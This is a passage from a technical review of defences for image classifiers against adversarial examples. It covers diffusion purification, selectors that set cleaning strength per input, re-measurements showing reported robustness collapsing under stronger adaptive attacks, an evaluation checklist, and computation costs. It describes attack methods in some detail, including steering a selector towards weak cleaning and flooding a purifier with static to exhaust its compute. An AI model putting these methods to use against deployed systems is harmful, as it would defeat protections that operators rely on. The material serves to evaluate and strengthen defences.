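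This argument favours purifiers that add most of their noise at the start. Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 schedule does the opposite, starting with only 30 steps of noise (σ = 0.05). Under the same argument, this limits the radius to 0.17, however much noise the later rounds add to the purified image.

Other designs fall outside the argument. GDMP's guidance compares each denoised image with the original input, and SSNI sets its noise level from a measurement of the original without first adding noise of a fixed size. Filters such as anisotropic diffusion add no noise. Lyu and colleagues think extensions of their theory could eventually cover purification more generally. Until then, evidence for these defences has to come from attacks designed to defeat them.

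## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

On a stored set of attacked images, a selector that finds a working cleaning strength whenever one exists scores at least as well as a defence with a fixed strength. This is no longer guaranteed when the attacker knows how the selector works. Each change to the image affects both the classifier's answer and the strength the selector chooses, so the attacker can search for a change that makes the selector choose a strength that fails.

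### How an attacker can use the selector

Suppose a defence cleans an image lightly if its score norm is below 60 and heavily otherwise. An attacker has two ways to alter a photograph of a dog, and each would fool the classifier after light cleaning but not after heavy cleaning.

| Change | Score norm | After light cleaning | After heavy cleaning | Selector picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
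| A | 90 | wrong | right | heavy | right |
| B | 55 | wrong | right | light | wrong |

If a test includes only change A, the photograph counts as defended. But an attacker who knows the threshold uses change B and succeeds, even though the model would have classified both versions correctly with a fixed heavy defence.

In symbols, let c(x′, s) be 1 if the defence labels the image x′ correctly at strength s, and let S(x′) be the strength that the selector picks. A fixed defence protects a photograph x if c(x + δ, s) = 1 for every permitted change δ. A per-input defence protects it if

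$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} c\big(x+\delta,\;S(x+\delta)\big)=1$$

An oracle that knows the true label would still do at least as well as any fixed strength, but a real selector can fail on an untested change even if it chose correctly on every change that researchers tested.

The next table sorts 100 invented images by whether each strength, used alone, gives the right label under every permitted change.

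| Images | Light cleaning | Heavy cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | holds | holds |
| 10 | holds | fails |
| 20 | fails | holds |
| 40 | fails | fails |

Fixed light cleaning protects 40 images and fixed heavy cleaning protects 50. A selector that always picked a strength that holds, whatever the attacker did, would protect 60. If the attacker could steer the selector to whichever strength fails, using a change that also fools the classifier at that strength, only the first 30 images would be safe, fewer than with either fixed strength. If the attacker can do this for a share q of the 30 images in the middle rows, the defence protects 60 − 30q images and beats fixed heavy cleaning only if q is below one third.

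A per-input defence beats a given fixed strength if it saves more images than it loses. It saves an image if the attacker could fool the classifier at the fixed strength, but no change to the image fools it at the strength the selector then chooses. It loses an image that was safe at the fixed strength if some change makes the selector choose a weaker strength and fools the classifier at that strength.

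A defender can try to meet this condition in two ways. The first is to base the strength of the cleaning on something the attacker can barely alter within the budget, such as whether the image is a scanned digit or a colour photograph. The second is to make sure that light cleaning can remove any change mild enough to receive it. DGAP, the defence for deepfake detectors, takes the second approach but met the condition only partly. Once the attacker knew the threshold, DGAP flagged about a third of the attacked recordings, down from more than 90%.

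### Nine defences under stronger attacks

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes models that run an optimisation on each input, because its standard attacks may not work properly on them. Researchers who propose such defences therefore design their own tests. Croce and colleagues checked nine of these defences, mostly with APGD, a variant of PGD, using several loss functions. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255.

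| Defence | Attack in the re-test | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | APGD on the classifier alone | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | APGD with BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | APGD on the classifier, and with BPDA and EOT on a shortened defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | RayS, which sees only the predicted labels | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
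| SOAP | APGD with BPDA, averaged over intermediate images | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | APGD | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | APGD with BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purifier | APGD with BPDA and EOT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP | APGD with EOT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine re-measured figures were lower than the reported ones, and four fell by more than half. The most common cause was that the original researchers had attacked the classifier alone and passed the resulting images to the defence. One example is closed-loop control, which corrects the network's internal activations to undo an attack. Its designers reported 50% accuracy and argued that attacking the complete defence was infeasible. Croce and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a copy they had trained and measured 34.5%, the figure in the table. They then based the attack on the gradient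 of the final corrected pass through the network, ignoring how the corrections would change as the image changed. The same 20-step PGD attack now reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

A default setting in AutoAttack made some of these tests weaker still. If AutoAttack fails to fool the classifier, it returns the original image instead of its best attempt. So when the classifier is already robust, most of the "attacked" images that researchers give the defence are unaltered. SODEF adds a layer that solves a differential equation, which should settle towards the same answer despite small disturbances. Its accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's output, but only 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the altered version of each image with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the classifier. The contrastive purifier adjusts an image until transformed copies of it have similar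 features. Its accuracy was 67.0% on AutoAttack's output, 63.9% with the altered images kept, and 58.4% when the attack took the purifier into account.

The anti-adversary defence adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer. Apart from rounding errors, this cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. But high confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss, which makes it harder for attacks that follow the loss to find adversarial images. The RayS attack needs only the predicted label, and after 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Images made by running APGD on the classifier alone lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

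ATLD+ moves each image towards what a trained discriminator network scores as clean. Part of its weakness was in the underlying classifier, which had a reported accuracy of 65.40% under a 100-step attack but only 7.7% under APGD. Attacks made on a different network had already worked better against the defence than attacks made on its own classifier, which suggests that the classifier's gradients were misleading.

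### When the defence weakens a robust classifier

SODEF, HD, AID-purifier and the contrastive purifier each scored below the adversarially trained classifier they were meant to protect. AID-purifier, which adjusts an image until a detector no longer classifies it as attacked, scored 5.5 points lower. The other three scored lower by two points or less, a small enough drop that chance or differences between attacks could matter. HD adjusts the image to raise the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. It lowered accuracy on one classifier from 63.0% to 61.0% but made almost no difference on two others.

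Later evidence supports the verdict on SODEF. Lee and Kim computed gradients through the extra layer and measured 49.28% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.69% for the classifier without it. They found a similar effect with diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues had presented as a useful addition to adversarial training.

| Adversarially trained classifier | No purification | 100 steps of noise | 200 steps of noise |
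|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| A stronger network | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT at 8/255. The better classifier lost 16 points at the higher setting. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network stable close to ordinary images, and purification may take an image outside that region because it moves the image further than the attack does. An operator who already has an adversarially trained classifier should test it alone before adding a purifier.

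AID-purifier seemed to help on SVHN at a budget of 12/255, where accuracy rose from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack lowered accuracy with the purifier to 25.0%, and Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% in the same setting.

### The two defences closest to choosing a strength

Of the nine defences, only SOAP explicitly chose a strength for each input, by picking one of eleven limits on the pixel changes. ADP partly does this, because it adjusts the size of its steps to the image but starts from the same amount of noise every time. The other seven used a fixed number of steps or a fixed integration time. The study is strong evidence against trusting early claims for test-time defences, but only SOAP's result is direct evidence about selectors.

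SOAP's reported accuracy of 51.02% was measured against FGSM, the single-step attack, on the classifier alone. FGSM often did more damage than PGD in the original tests, which should have raised suspicion, because PGD's many small steps ought to find a change at least as harmful as one large step. BPDA usually takes the gradient at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over the intermediate images that SOAP produces on the way. This pushes all of those images towards a wrong label, and after 1,000 iterations SOAP's accuracy was 3.7%.

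The attacker in the dog example had to mislead the selector, but the attack on SOAP may not have needed to, because the selector can't help if every candidate image gets the wrong label. Croce and colleagues don't report how many images still had a cap that worked, so it is unclear how many of the failures a better selector could have prevented.

The original evaluation of ADP used BPDA unnecessarily, since ADP consists of ordinary passes through neural networks and standard software can compute its gradient. Ten APGD steps, each averaging 200 runs to reduce the effect of the noise, brought accuracy down to 33.7%. Lee and Kim later got a similar result, 33.48%, with 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step, which makes the figure more credible. Croce and colleagues left the adaptive step size out of their gradient, but including it did not improve the attack. ADP still protected about a third of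 the images on a classifier that had no robustness of its own.

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but say the results do not rule out the whole approach. Adjusting a model at test time has helped with natural changes such as blur and bad weather. A test-time defence can also alter an input almost without restriction, which a fixed network cannot do. The defender's extra computation could also become an advantage if it forces the attacker to use even more.

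### Eight measurements of DiffPure

DiffPure's measured accuracy has depended more on the attack than on any change to the defence. The table lists results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The first row gives Nie and colleagues' original claim, as Liu and Wei cite it.

| Measured by | Attack | How the attacker got gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% |
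| Lee and Kim | BPDA with EOT | purifier treated as leaving the image unchanged | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | surrogate process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | surrogate process | 46.84% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD, new noise at test time | through the purifier | 71.9% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD with EOT, new noise at test time | through the purifier | 59.3% |
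| Liu and Wei | PGD, same noise at test time | through the purifier | 23.7% |

Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory because the software must store the intermediate results of every denoising step, and 100 steps exceed the capacity of most graphics cards. The adjoint method avoids storing these results by solving a second equation backwards through the process. It is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solver can make the gradient inaccurate.

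In Lee and Kim's surrogate process, the diffusion model removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through this shorter version and then tests the altered image on the full defence. In SSNI's experiments, the attack used steps five times as large, which reduces 100 denoising steps to 20. The gradient is slightly wrong but much more useful to the attacker. Replacing the adjoint method with the surrogate process lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy by 27.54 points under the same type of attack.

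PGD with EOT also beat AutoAttack, by 16.76 points on DiffPure and 26.05 points on ADP. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the margins were 2.25 and 6.25 points. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers, computing gradients directly through the whole defence if memory allows and through a surrogate process if not.

Other researchers got similar results. Liu and Wei cite a re-evaluation by Li and colleagues that found 45.83%, and the SSNI experiments measured 47.98%. Results on ImageNet differ more. With 20 PGD steps, 20 EOT runs and a budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% for DiffPure, while the SSNI experiments measured 30.34%. Different samplers or test images may explain the gap, which is more than twice SSNI's improvement in the same setting. Researchers should therefore compare a new defence with a baseline they ran themselves, not with a figure from another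 paper.

The drop to 23.7% in the last row has a different cause. This attacker knows the random noise the defence will draw. Liu and Wei checked whether ordinary attacks do less damage because they are built for a different draw of noise. They fixed the noise during the attack and used a different fixed draw at test time. Accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, close to the results with fresh noise.

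EOT reduces this mismatch but cannot remove it, since the best change on average is rarely the best change for a particular draw. Liu and Wei explain the remaining protection geometrically. Near most images, the changes that fool a classifier lie within a narrow cone around one direction, and a change outside the cone does little harm. They tested this on an undefended classifier and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by gradually turning a random change towards the most harmful one. For most images, accuracy fell suddenly rather than steadily. An attack on a random defence succeeds to the extent that it falls inside the cone for the noise the defence draws.

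Their model predicts that a better-aligned attack, perhaps one that averages many more runs, would push accuracy below current figures. They measured weakly aligned attacks, whose correlation with the best change reached about 0.2, and a perfectly aligned one, but nothing in between. The accuracies measured with fresh noise are therefore still upper bounds. If an attacker cannot predict the noise and has a single attempt, the best available estimate of accuracy is somewhere below 47%. The known-noise result matters more if the defender reuses the same random seed or an attacker can learn it.

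### Attacks designed for one defence

Lee and Kim's defence, the schedule of eight rounds, scored 55.82% where DiffPure scored 46.84%. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, and did not develop one for the new defence. Attacks designed for a specific defence have usually lowered the scores claimed for earlier defences. Lee and Kim did make some effort to adapt the attack, by varying the number of rounds through which they computed gradients and reporting the worst result, but 55.82% is still the result of one type of attack.

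Räber and colleagues study purifiers that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The history of such defences is a warning in itself. One group found that JPEG compression gave good protection, and another then wrote a version of JPEG with usable gradients and bypassed it completely. Räber and colleagues tried four attacks besides ordinary PGD through the purifier:

- The first is BPDA in its usual form.
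- The second trains a separate neural network to imitate the purifier and takes gradients from the imitation.
- The third ignores the classifier and looks for changes that make the reconstruction as distorted as possible.
- The fourth applies to purifiers with an adjustable setting. It takes gradients from whichever setting produces the most harmful change, even if the defence uses another.

The fourth attack is especially relevant to per-input defences, because gradients at a different strength from the one the selector picks may be more useful to the attacker.

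On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best of these attacks reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.24% when its inputs were first compressed with JPEG. With CRDR, a learned compressor, accuracy was 8.60% in a mode that favours fidelity to the input and 21.18% in a mode that favours realistic detail. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions make a purifier harder to attack for reasons other than poor gradients. Diffusion models also produce realistic images, so part of their resistance may be genuine too. However, most of these attacks used only ten PGD iterations, which is too few to be confident that they had reached their limit.

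The two most recent developments concern attacks that standard tests leave out. *TARO* describes how DiffBreak (2025) defeated standard diffusion purification with smooth, low-frequency changes, chosen to keep the image visually similar to the original. These changes may exceed a budget like 8/255, so the result is not directly comparable with the table of DiffPure scores. But it fits Liu and Wei's finding that denoising leaves changes along natural directions largely intact.

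TARO's other contribution concerns purifiers that run an optimisation of their own. Suppose each purification step moves the image x by gradient descent on a loss ℓ with step size η. The effect of a small change in the image before the step on the image after it is

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\eta\nabla\ell(x_i),\qquad \frac{\partial x_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}=I-\eta\nabla^2\ell(x_i)$$

where I is the identity, which leaves a change as it was, and ∇²ℓ is the curvature of the loss. If the attacker's software treats ∇ℓ as a constant, the curvature term disappears and the attack becomes BPDA without anyone having intended it.

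With η = 0.1, each step halves a change in a direction where the curvature is 5, so 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. The steps don't affect a change in a flat direction. An attacker who ignores the curvature gives both directions the same weight, and so uses part of the budget on changes that the purifier will erase. The TARO paper found that this mistake can make an optimisation-based purifier look much more robust than it is.

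### What a BPDA result can hide

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports results for the same purifiers under several attacks. The table gives each purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first with a fixed strength and then with SSNI's sigmoid formula.

| Attack | DiffPure | with SSNI | GDMP | with SSNI | Lee and Kim | with SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
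| BPDA with EOT | 81.90% | 82.10% | 79.88% | 80.99% | 88.40% | 87.30% |
| AutoAttack | 66.73% | 66.94% | 64.48% | 66.53% | 69.92% | 72.27% |
| Diff-PGD | 54.95% | 56.10% | 41.45% | 42.91% | 59.02% | 61.43% |
| DiffAttack | 47.16% | 48.15% | 54.27% | 55.81% | 56.04% | 56.80% |
| PGD with EOT | 47.98% | 48.63% | 36.72% | 40.95% | 56.05% | 56.45% |

Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to make the altered image look natural. The DiffAttack in this table changes the image's representation inside a diffusion model and is unrelated to the 2023 method of the same name.

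DiffPure's accuracy is 33.92 points higher under BPDA with EOT than under PGD with EOT. SSNI, which sets the strength for each input, changes DiffPure's accuracy by about a point at most under any of the five attacks, so the choice of attack affects measured accuracy far more than the choice between fixed and per-input strength. Accuracy did rise with SSNI in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but these are not independent because the same defences and images recur.

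BPDA inflates some scores more than others, so it can rank defences incorrectly. Lee and Kim tested three versions of GDMP, one without guidance and two with different kinds of guidance. The versions' accuracy ranged from 6.88% to 38.44% under PGD with EOT, but was 75.23%, 75.59% and 74.02% under BPDA, which makes them look equivalent. DISCO, a purifier that predicts clean pixel values with a neural network, had an accuracy of 47.18% under BPDA and 0% under the stronger PGD with EOT.

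Testing only with BPDA can also miss the harm that a selector does. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim's purifier had an accuracy of 88.40% with its fixed schedule and 88.41% with SSNI's linear formula, which sets the noise for each input. Under PGD with EOT, the linear formula lowered the purifier's accuracy from 56.05% to 53.71%.

BPDA has a further problem against a per-input defence, because its gradient doesn't show how changing the input would affect the strength. The selector still runs during the attack, but the attacker has no gradient to help find changes that would mislead it. When a paper reports BPDA with EOT as its only strong attack, its robust accuracy is therefore best read as a loose upper bound. We can't tell how the defence compares with others, including the fixed-strength version of the same one, until someone attacks both with gradients through the purifier.

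The PGD attack in the SSNI paper recomputes the noise level for the current image at each step before averaging the gradients. But its only objective is to raise the classifier's loss, with no separate term that rewards a lower score norm.

A stricter test would add such a term, as ADP's designers did in one of their attacks. The Diff-PGD result is somewhat reassuring because natural-looking changes should tend to have lower score norms, yet SSNI still did slightly better than the fixed strength. But that attack ran for only five iterations and did not target SSNI's selector.

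### A checklist for judging a claim

The first six questions apply to any purifier and are based largely on advice from Croce and colleagues and from Lee and Kim. The last four apply to defences that set their own strength.

1. What may the attacker do and know? The paper should give the norm, the budget, and whether the attacker knows every part of the defence, including the selector and the random noise.
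2. Did the researchers attack the complete defence? Images made for the classifier alone are a useful first test, provided that the researchers keep failed attempts in altered form instead of replacing them with the originals.
3. How did they compute gradients? Direct gradients are best, followed by a shortened version of the purifier. BPDA is a useful extra attack but not sufficient alone, and gradients through an inner optimisation must include its curvature.
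4. Did they average over enough random runs? Accuracy should stop falling as the number of runs grows. A result with known noise helps to separate real cleaning from the attacker's uncertainty.
5. Do any results suggest that the attack is broken? One large step should not beat many small ones, and an attack that sees only labels should not beat one that uses gradients. Accuracy should also collapse as the budget grows. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so on CIFAR-10, with its ten equally common classes, no defence can honestly score above 10%.
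6. Did they count an image as defended only if it survived every attack? Reporting each attack separately hides images that fall to one attack but not another. The test must also be large enough. With 512 images and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way.
7. Did anyone try to mislead the selector? The attack should include a term that pushes the measured signal towards weaker cleaning, and a second version that pushes it towards excessive cleaning. Gradients from strengths that the selector did not pick are also worth trying.
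8. Which strengths did the selector choose during the attack? If attacked images receive much lighter cleaning once the attacker knows the rule, the attacker has found a way to steer it.
9. How many images survive at every strength the selector can choose, when the researchers attack each strength separately? This estimates the score if an attacker could steer the selector freely, like the 30 images out of 100 in the invented example.
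10. Does the defence beat the best fixed strength and the classifier with no purifier? The researchers should tune the fixed strength with equal care, use the same images, and design a separate attack for each system, because reusing images made for one system favours the others.

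## What the extra computation costs and buys

A plain classifier needs one pass through a neural network to label an image, while a diffusion purifier may need several hundred. A per-input defence can reduce this computation by giving most inputs little or no purification, but the measurement used to choose the amount also takes computation.

### A cost model

Let m be the cost of the measurement, s the cost of strong purification, l the cost of whatever the other inputs receive, and q the share of inputs that the selector sends to strong purification. The average cost per input is

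$$C = m + q\,s + (1-q)\,l$$

Suppose the measurement is a trial purification of 40 denoising steps, strong purification takes 200 steps, and unflagged inputs get no further treatment, so l = 0. If the selector flags 5% of inputs, the average is 40 + 0.05 × 200 = 50 steps per input, half as many as a fixed defence that uses 100 steps on every input. The two defences use the same average number of steps when the selector flags 30% of inputs. If it flags every input, the average is 240 steps.

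DGAP, the defence for deepfake detectors, has this structure. On the AASIST detector, its strong level was 280 steps and the best fixed level was 160. DGAP flagged 5.1% of unattacked recordings, so strong purification adds about 14 steps to their average. If computation is proportional to the number of steps, DGAP uses less than the best fixed level on these recordings as long as its trial takes fewer than about 145 steps. On Res-TSSDNet, the strong level was 160 steps, the best fixed level was 120, and DGAP flagged 23.9% of unattacked recordings, so the trial would have to take fewer than about 80 steps.

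Some inputs also take much longer than the average. In the invented example, a flagged input takes 240 steps, 2.4 times as many as under the fixed defence, which matters if the system has to answer within a time limit. Graphics cards usually process inputs in batches, and a batch of 32 has an 81% chance of containing at least one flagged input. If the whole batch has to wait for its slowest input, the typical delay is close to the worst case, even though most inputs need only the trial. An operator can avoid this by putting flagged inputs in separate batches, but those inputs then wait longer.

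### Attackers who want to be flagged

Attackers can deliberately trigger the route that uses more computation. If they supply a share a of the traffic and the selector flags all of it, the average in the example rises to 50 + 190a steps per input. The saving over the fixed defence disappears once attackers send about 26% of the inputs, and a system with computing power for only 50 steps per input would fall behind at a much lower share.

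This kind of attack is easier than changing a label. The attacker doesn't have to fool the classifier, and no perturbation budget applies because the picture doesn't have to look normal. An image of random static would probably trigger a selector based on the score norm.

The damage depends on the gap between the usual amount of computation and the maximum. SSNI's sigmoid formula never assigns more than t* + b noise steps, so with t* = 100 and b = 20, the static would get at most 20% more purification than under the fixed defence. The gap is much larger for a defence that stops when a loss falls below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues' purifier for Stable Diffusion averaged 3 seconds per photograph at its published threshold, but 15 seconds when it ran all 100 repetitions. An attacker could therefore make it take about five times as long per photograph by submitting photographs that never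 reach the threshold.

The operator can limit the number of strong purifications per user or per minute, but then has to decide what to do with flagged inputs above the limit. Delaying or rejecting them harms honest users whose inputs were wrongly flagged. Purifying them lightly allows a two-stage attack, in which the attacker floods the system with static and then submits an adversarial example that only strong purification would have stopped. Raising the selector's threshold reduces the computation spent on false alarms but also lets more real attacks through.

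### Measured running times

Croce and colleagues timed the nine test-time defences in their case study against the same classifier without the defence.

| Defence | Running time, relative to the classifier alone |
|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× |
| ATLD+ | 4× |
| Anti-adversary | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 40× |
| HD | 46× |
| Closed-loop control | 59× |
| ADP | 176× |
| Contrastive purifier | 407× |
| SOAP | 518× |

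The ratios depend on the classifier, the hardware and the quality of the code, so small differences between them mean little. The results show no sign that more computation gave more protection. SOAP, the slowest, kept only 3.7% accuracy under attack, and the contrastive purifier scored slightly below the classifier it was protecting. ADP is the best argument for the extra computation, because it raised accuracy under attack to about a third for a classifier with no robustness of its own.

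The relevant comparison for SSNI is the same purifier at a fixed strength. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports how long it takes to purify one image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The table shows these times in seconds for the sigmoid version.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, SSNI | ImageNet, fixed | ImageNet, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
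| DiffPure | 3.93 | 4.47 | 8.98 | 14.44 |
| GDMP | 5.17 | 5.83 | 11.27 | 16.75 |
| Lee and Kim | 14.90 | 15.53 | 35.09 | 40.63 |

The paper describes the extra step as "lightweight". That is fair for CIFAR-10, where SSNI adds 4% to 14% to the running time, but not for DiffPure on ImageNet, where it adds 61%. The absolute increase is almost the same for all three purifiers, at 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about 5.5 seconds on ImageNet. This suggests that measuring the score norm accounts for nearly all of the increase, and that SSNI saved little time by giving the image fewer noise steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the timed image was clean or attacked. A clean image should get less noise than an attacked one, so the average time per image in use depends on the proportion of each.

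On ImageNet, adding SSNI to DiffPure took an extra 5.5 seconds and raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points and clean accuracy by 2.0. Replacing DiffPure with Lee and Kim's fixed schedule of eight rounds took an extra 26 seconds and raised robust accuracy by 12.1 points and clean accuracy by 2.0. That is roughly 0.6 points of robust accuracy per extra second for SSNI and 0.5 for the fixed schedule, a difference too small to favour either.

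Neither figure shows whether the selector is the best use of 5.5 seconds. In the same time, a fixed DiffPure could run about 60% more denoising steps, or average the answers from several shorter runs. Lee and Kim's experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that averaging can recover much of the clean accuracy lost to heavy noise, and SSNI's most consistent gains are also in clean accuracy. The SSNI paper doesn't include a fair test, which would give the fixed defence the same average time on the same hardware and tune how it uses that time.

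### Saving votes in randomised smoothing

Certification in randomised smoothing is a cleaner example, because researchers have compared input-dependent and fixed computation at equal running time. The usual procedure takes 100,000 votes for every image to get a tight lower bound on p, the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) varied the number of votes by image but kept the noise size σ the same.

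1. Take 1,000 votes and calculate a range that very probably contains the true value of p.
2. For each end of that range, look up how many votes would keep the certified radius within a chosen distance, such as 0.05, of the radius that 100,000 votes would give. Use the larger number.
3. Take the remaining votes and calculate the radius as usual.

The lookup table depends only on p, σ, the error rate and the permitted loss, so it takes about a second to compute and works for any classifier.

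Images need very different numbers of votes because the formula for the radius is steepest when p is close to 1. With σ = 1.0, an error rate of 0.1% and a permitted loss of 0.05, an image with p = 0.80 needs about 5,000 votes, one with p = 0.99 needs about 17,000, and one whose votes all agree needs about 82,000. The images that the classifier labels most consistently under noise need the most computation, because it takes a large sample to show that a different vote is extremely rare.

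On 500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 1.0, the full 100,000 votes per photograph took 962 minutes on one graphics card, or nearly two minutes each. Choosing the number of votes separately for each photograph reduced the total to 250 minutes, with an average of about 26,000 votes. Chen and colleagues then gave every photograph 26,000 votes, which took the same time.

| Votes | Time | Average certified radius | Largest loss of radius | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 3.0 | Certified at 3.5 |
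|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen per image | 250 min | 0.958 | 0.05 | 31.8% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Same for all images | 250 min | 0.917 | 0.35 | 32.6% | 16.6% | 0% |

The 0% appears because 26,000 votes, even if unanimous, cannot prove a radius above about 3.46. The per-image method gives better results at large radii but slightly worse ones at small radii, where it uses fewer votes. At σ = 0.5 the time fell from 962 to 317 minutes, and on CIFAR-10 the average number of votes fell to about a fifth.

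Varying the number of votes per image avoids the trouble with choosing σ per image, because the smoothed classifier doesn't change. The proof of the radius still holds, and only the precision of the estimate varies. An attacker who pushed every image towards unanimous votes could raise the number of votes only to the 100,000 that the fixed procedure already takes. Dual smoothing, which chooses σ per image, makes certification 60% slower.

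The first 1,000 votes influence how many more the method takes, and it then counts them again in the final total, so its stated error rate is not strictly exact. Leaving them out of the final total would correct this and require at most 1,000 extra votes per image.

### Fast defences that treat every input alike

A per-input defence also has to compete with fixed defences designed for speed. *NADD* reports 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, a newer card than the A100, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight rounds. NADD is faster mostly because its diffusion model needs only 29 denoising steps, compared with 100 for DiffPure and 620 for Lee and Kim's schedule. At these speeds, purifying a million images one at a time on one card would take about 12 days with NADD, 48 days with DiffPure and 18 months with Lee and Kim's schedule.

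NADD uses much more noise than DiffPure and prevents the picture from drifting into another class by pulling it back towards the input.

1. Add heavy noise to the input.
2. Choose a target by moving the original input in a random direction, by a distance between a set minimum and maximum.
3. Denoise in a few large steps, mixing each step with a pull towards the target. The pull weakens as the noise falls.
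4. Switch the pull off before the end, and let the diffusion model finish alone.

The pull needs a minimum distance and an early switch-off because the input may contain an attack, which the pull would restore. Restoring the attack was the weakness of GDMP's guidance. When the researchers left the pull on until the end, NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to zero. The best time to switch it off differed between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so a fixed setting is a compromise.

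On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, NADD had 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper presents the robust accuracy as a record, 2.08 points above Lee and Kim's 42.15%, but the two figures come from different attacks. Lee and Kim reported theirs under PGD with EOT, which is usually stronger against diffusion purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD's own robust accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD with EOT. A gap a fifth as large on ImageNet would erase its lead over Lee and Kim.

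The CIFAR-10 comparison under PGD with EOT is better matched, and there NADD beat Lee and Kim's defence by 3.7 points. Adversarial training still did better, and it needs no purifier. The researchers left attacks designed specifically against NADD to future work. NADD's speed is therefore better supported than its accuracy.

Running times, like accuracies, can't be compared reliably between papers. Lee and Kim's defence took 35 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 in the SSNI tests but 47 seconds on an H100 in the NADD tests. It was about four times slower than DiffPure in the first tests and eleven times slower in the second. Even so, differences in code and hardware can't easily explain why DiffPure with SSNI took 14.44 seconds and NADD took about one. Before adding a selector to a slow purifier, an operator should check whether a faster purifier would leave time for stronger or repeated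 cleaning of every input.

Some defences add no running time. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) changes only the last layer of a trained classifier, which combines the features that earlier layers extract from the image. The method uses the training data to find the main directions in which the features vary, scores each direction by how much the features vary along it and how strongly each class relies on it, and removes the low-scoring directions from the layer's weights. This happens once, before deployment, and does not change the network's size. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness on several data sets, including for classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. Because the result is an ordinary network, standard attacks can test it without modification.

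### Slow defences are expensive to test

Attacking a purifier takes many times more computation than running it. On ImageNet, the usual PGD attack takes 20 steps and averages 20 runs at each, so it sends every image through the purifier 400 times. Lee and Kim's defence takes 35 seconds per run, so attacking one image would take 3.9 hours, not counting the backward passes that compute the gradient. At that rate, a test set of 512 images would take 83 days on one card. A shortened purifier with a fifth of the steps would reduce this to about 17 days, and processing images in batches would reduce it further.

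Researchers therefore shorten the test, usually by attacking only 512 images. The sampling error on so few images is about 4 points, which is larger than most of the gains reported for SSNI. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 9,600 images, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Comparing two defences on the same images is more precise, but a difference of half a point would still be hard to establish.

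Another way to save computation is to use fewer attack steps, and Räber and colleagues measured what that can miss. CRDR, one of the learned compressors they tested, processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds on a consumer graphics card, whereas Lee and Kim's defence took more than an hour. Räber and colleagues could therefore run PGD against CRDR for up to 400 steps on 5,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind CRDR in its realistic mode.

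| Budget | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.10% | 23.30% | 20.84% | 19.94% | 19.22% |
| 8/255 | 24.36% | 10.86% | 8.86% | 7.46% | 6.46% |

At the smaller budget, a test that stopped at ten steps would have overstated accuracy by almost 17 points. Most of the drop in accuracy came by step 50, and the results had nearly settled by step 200.

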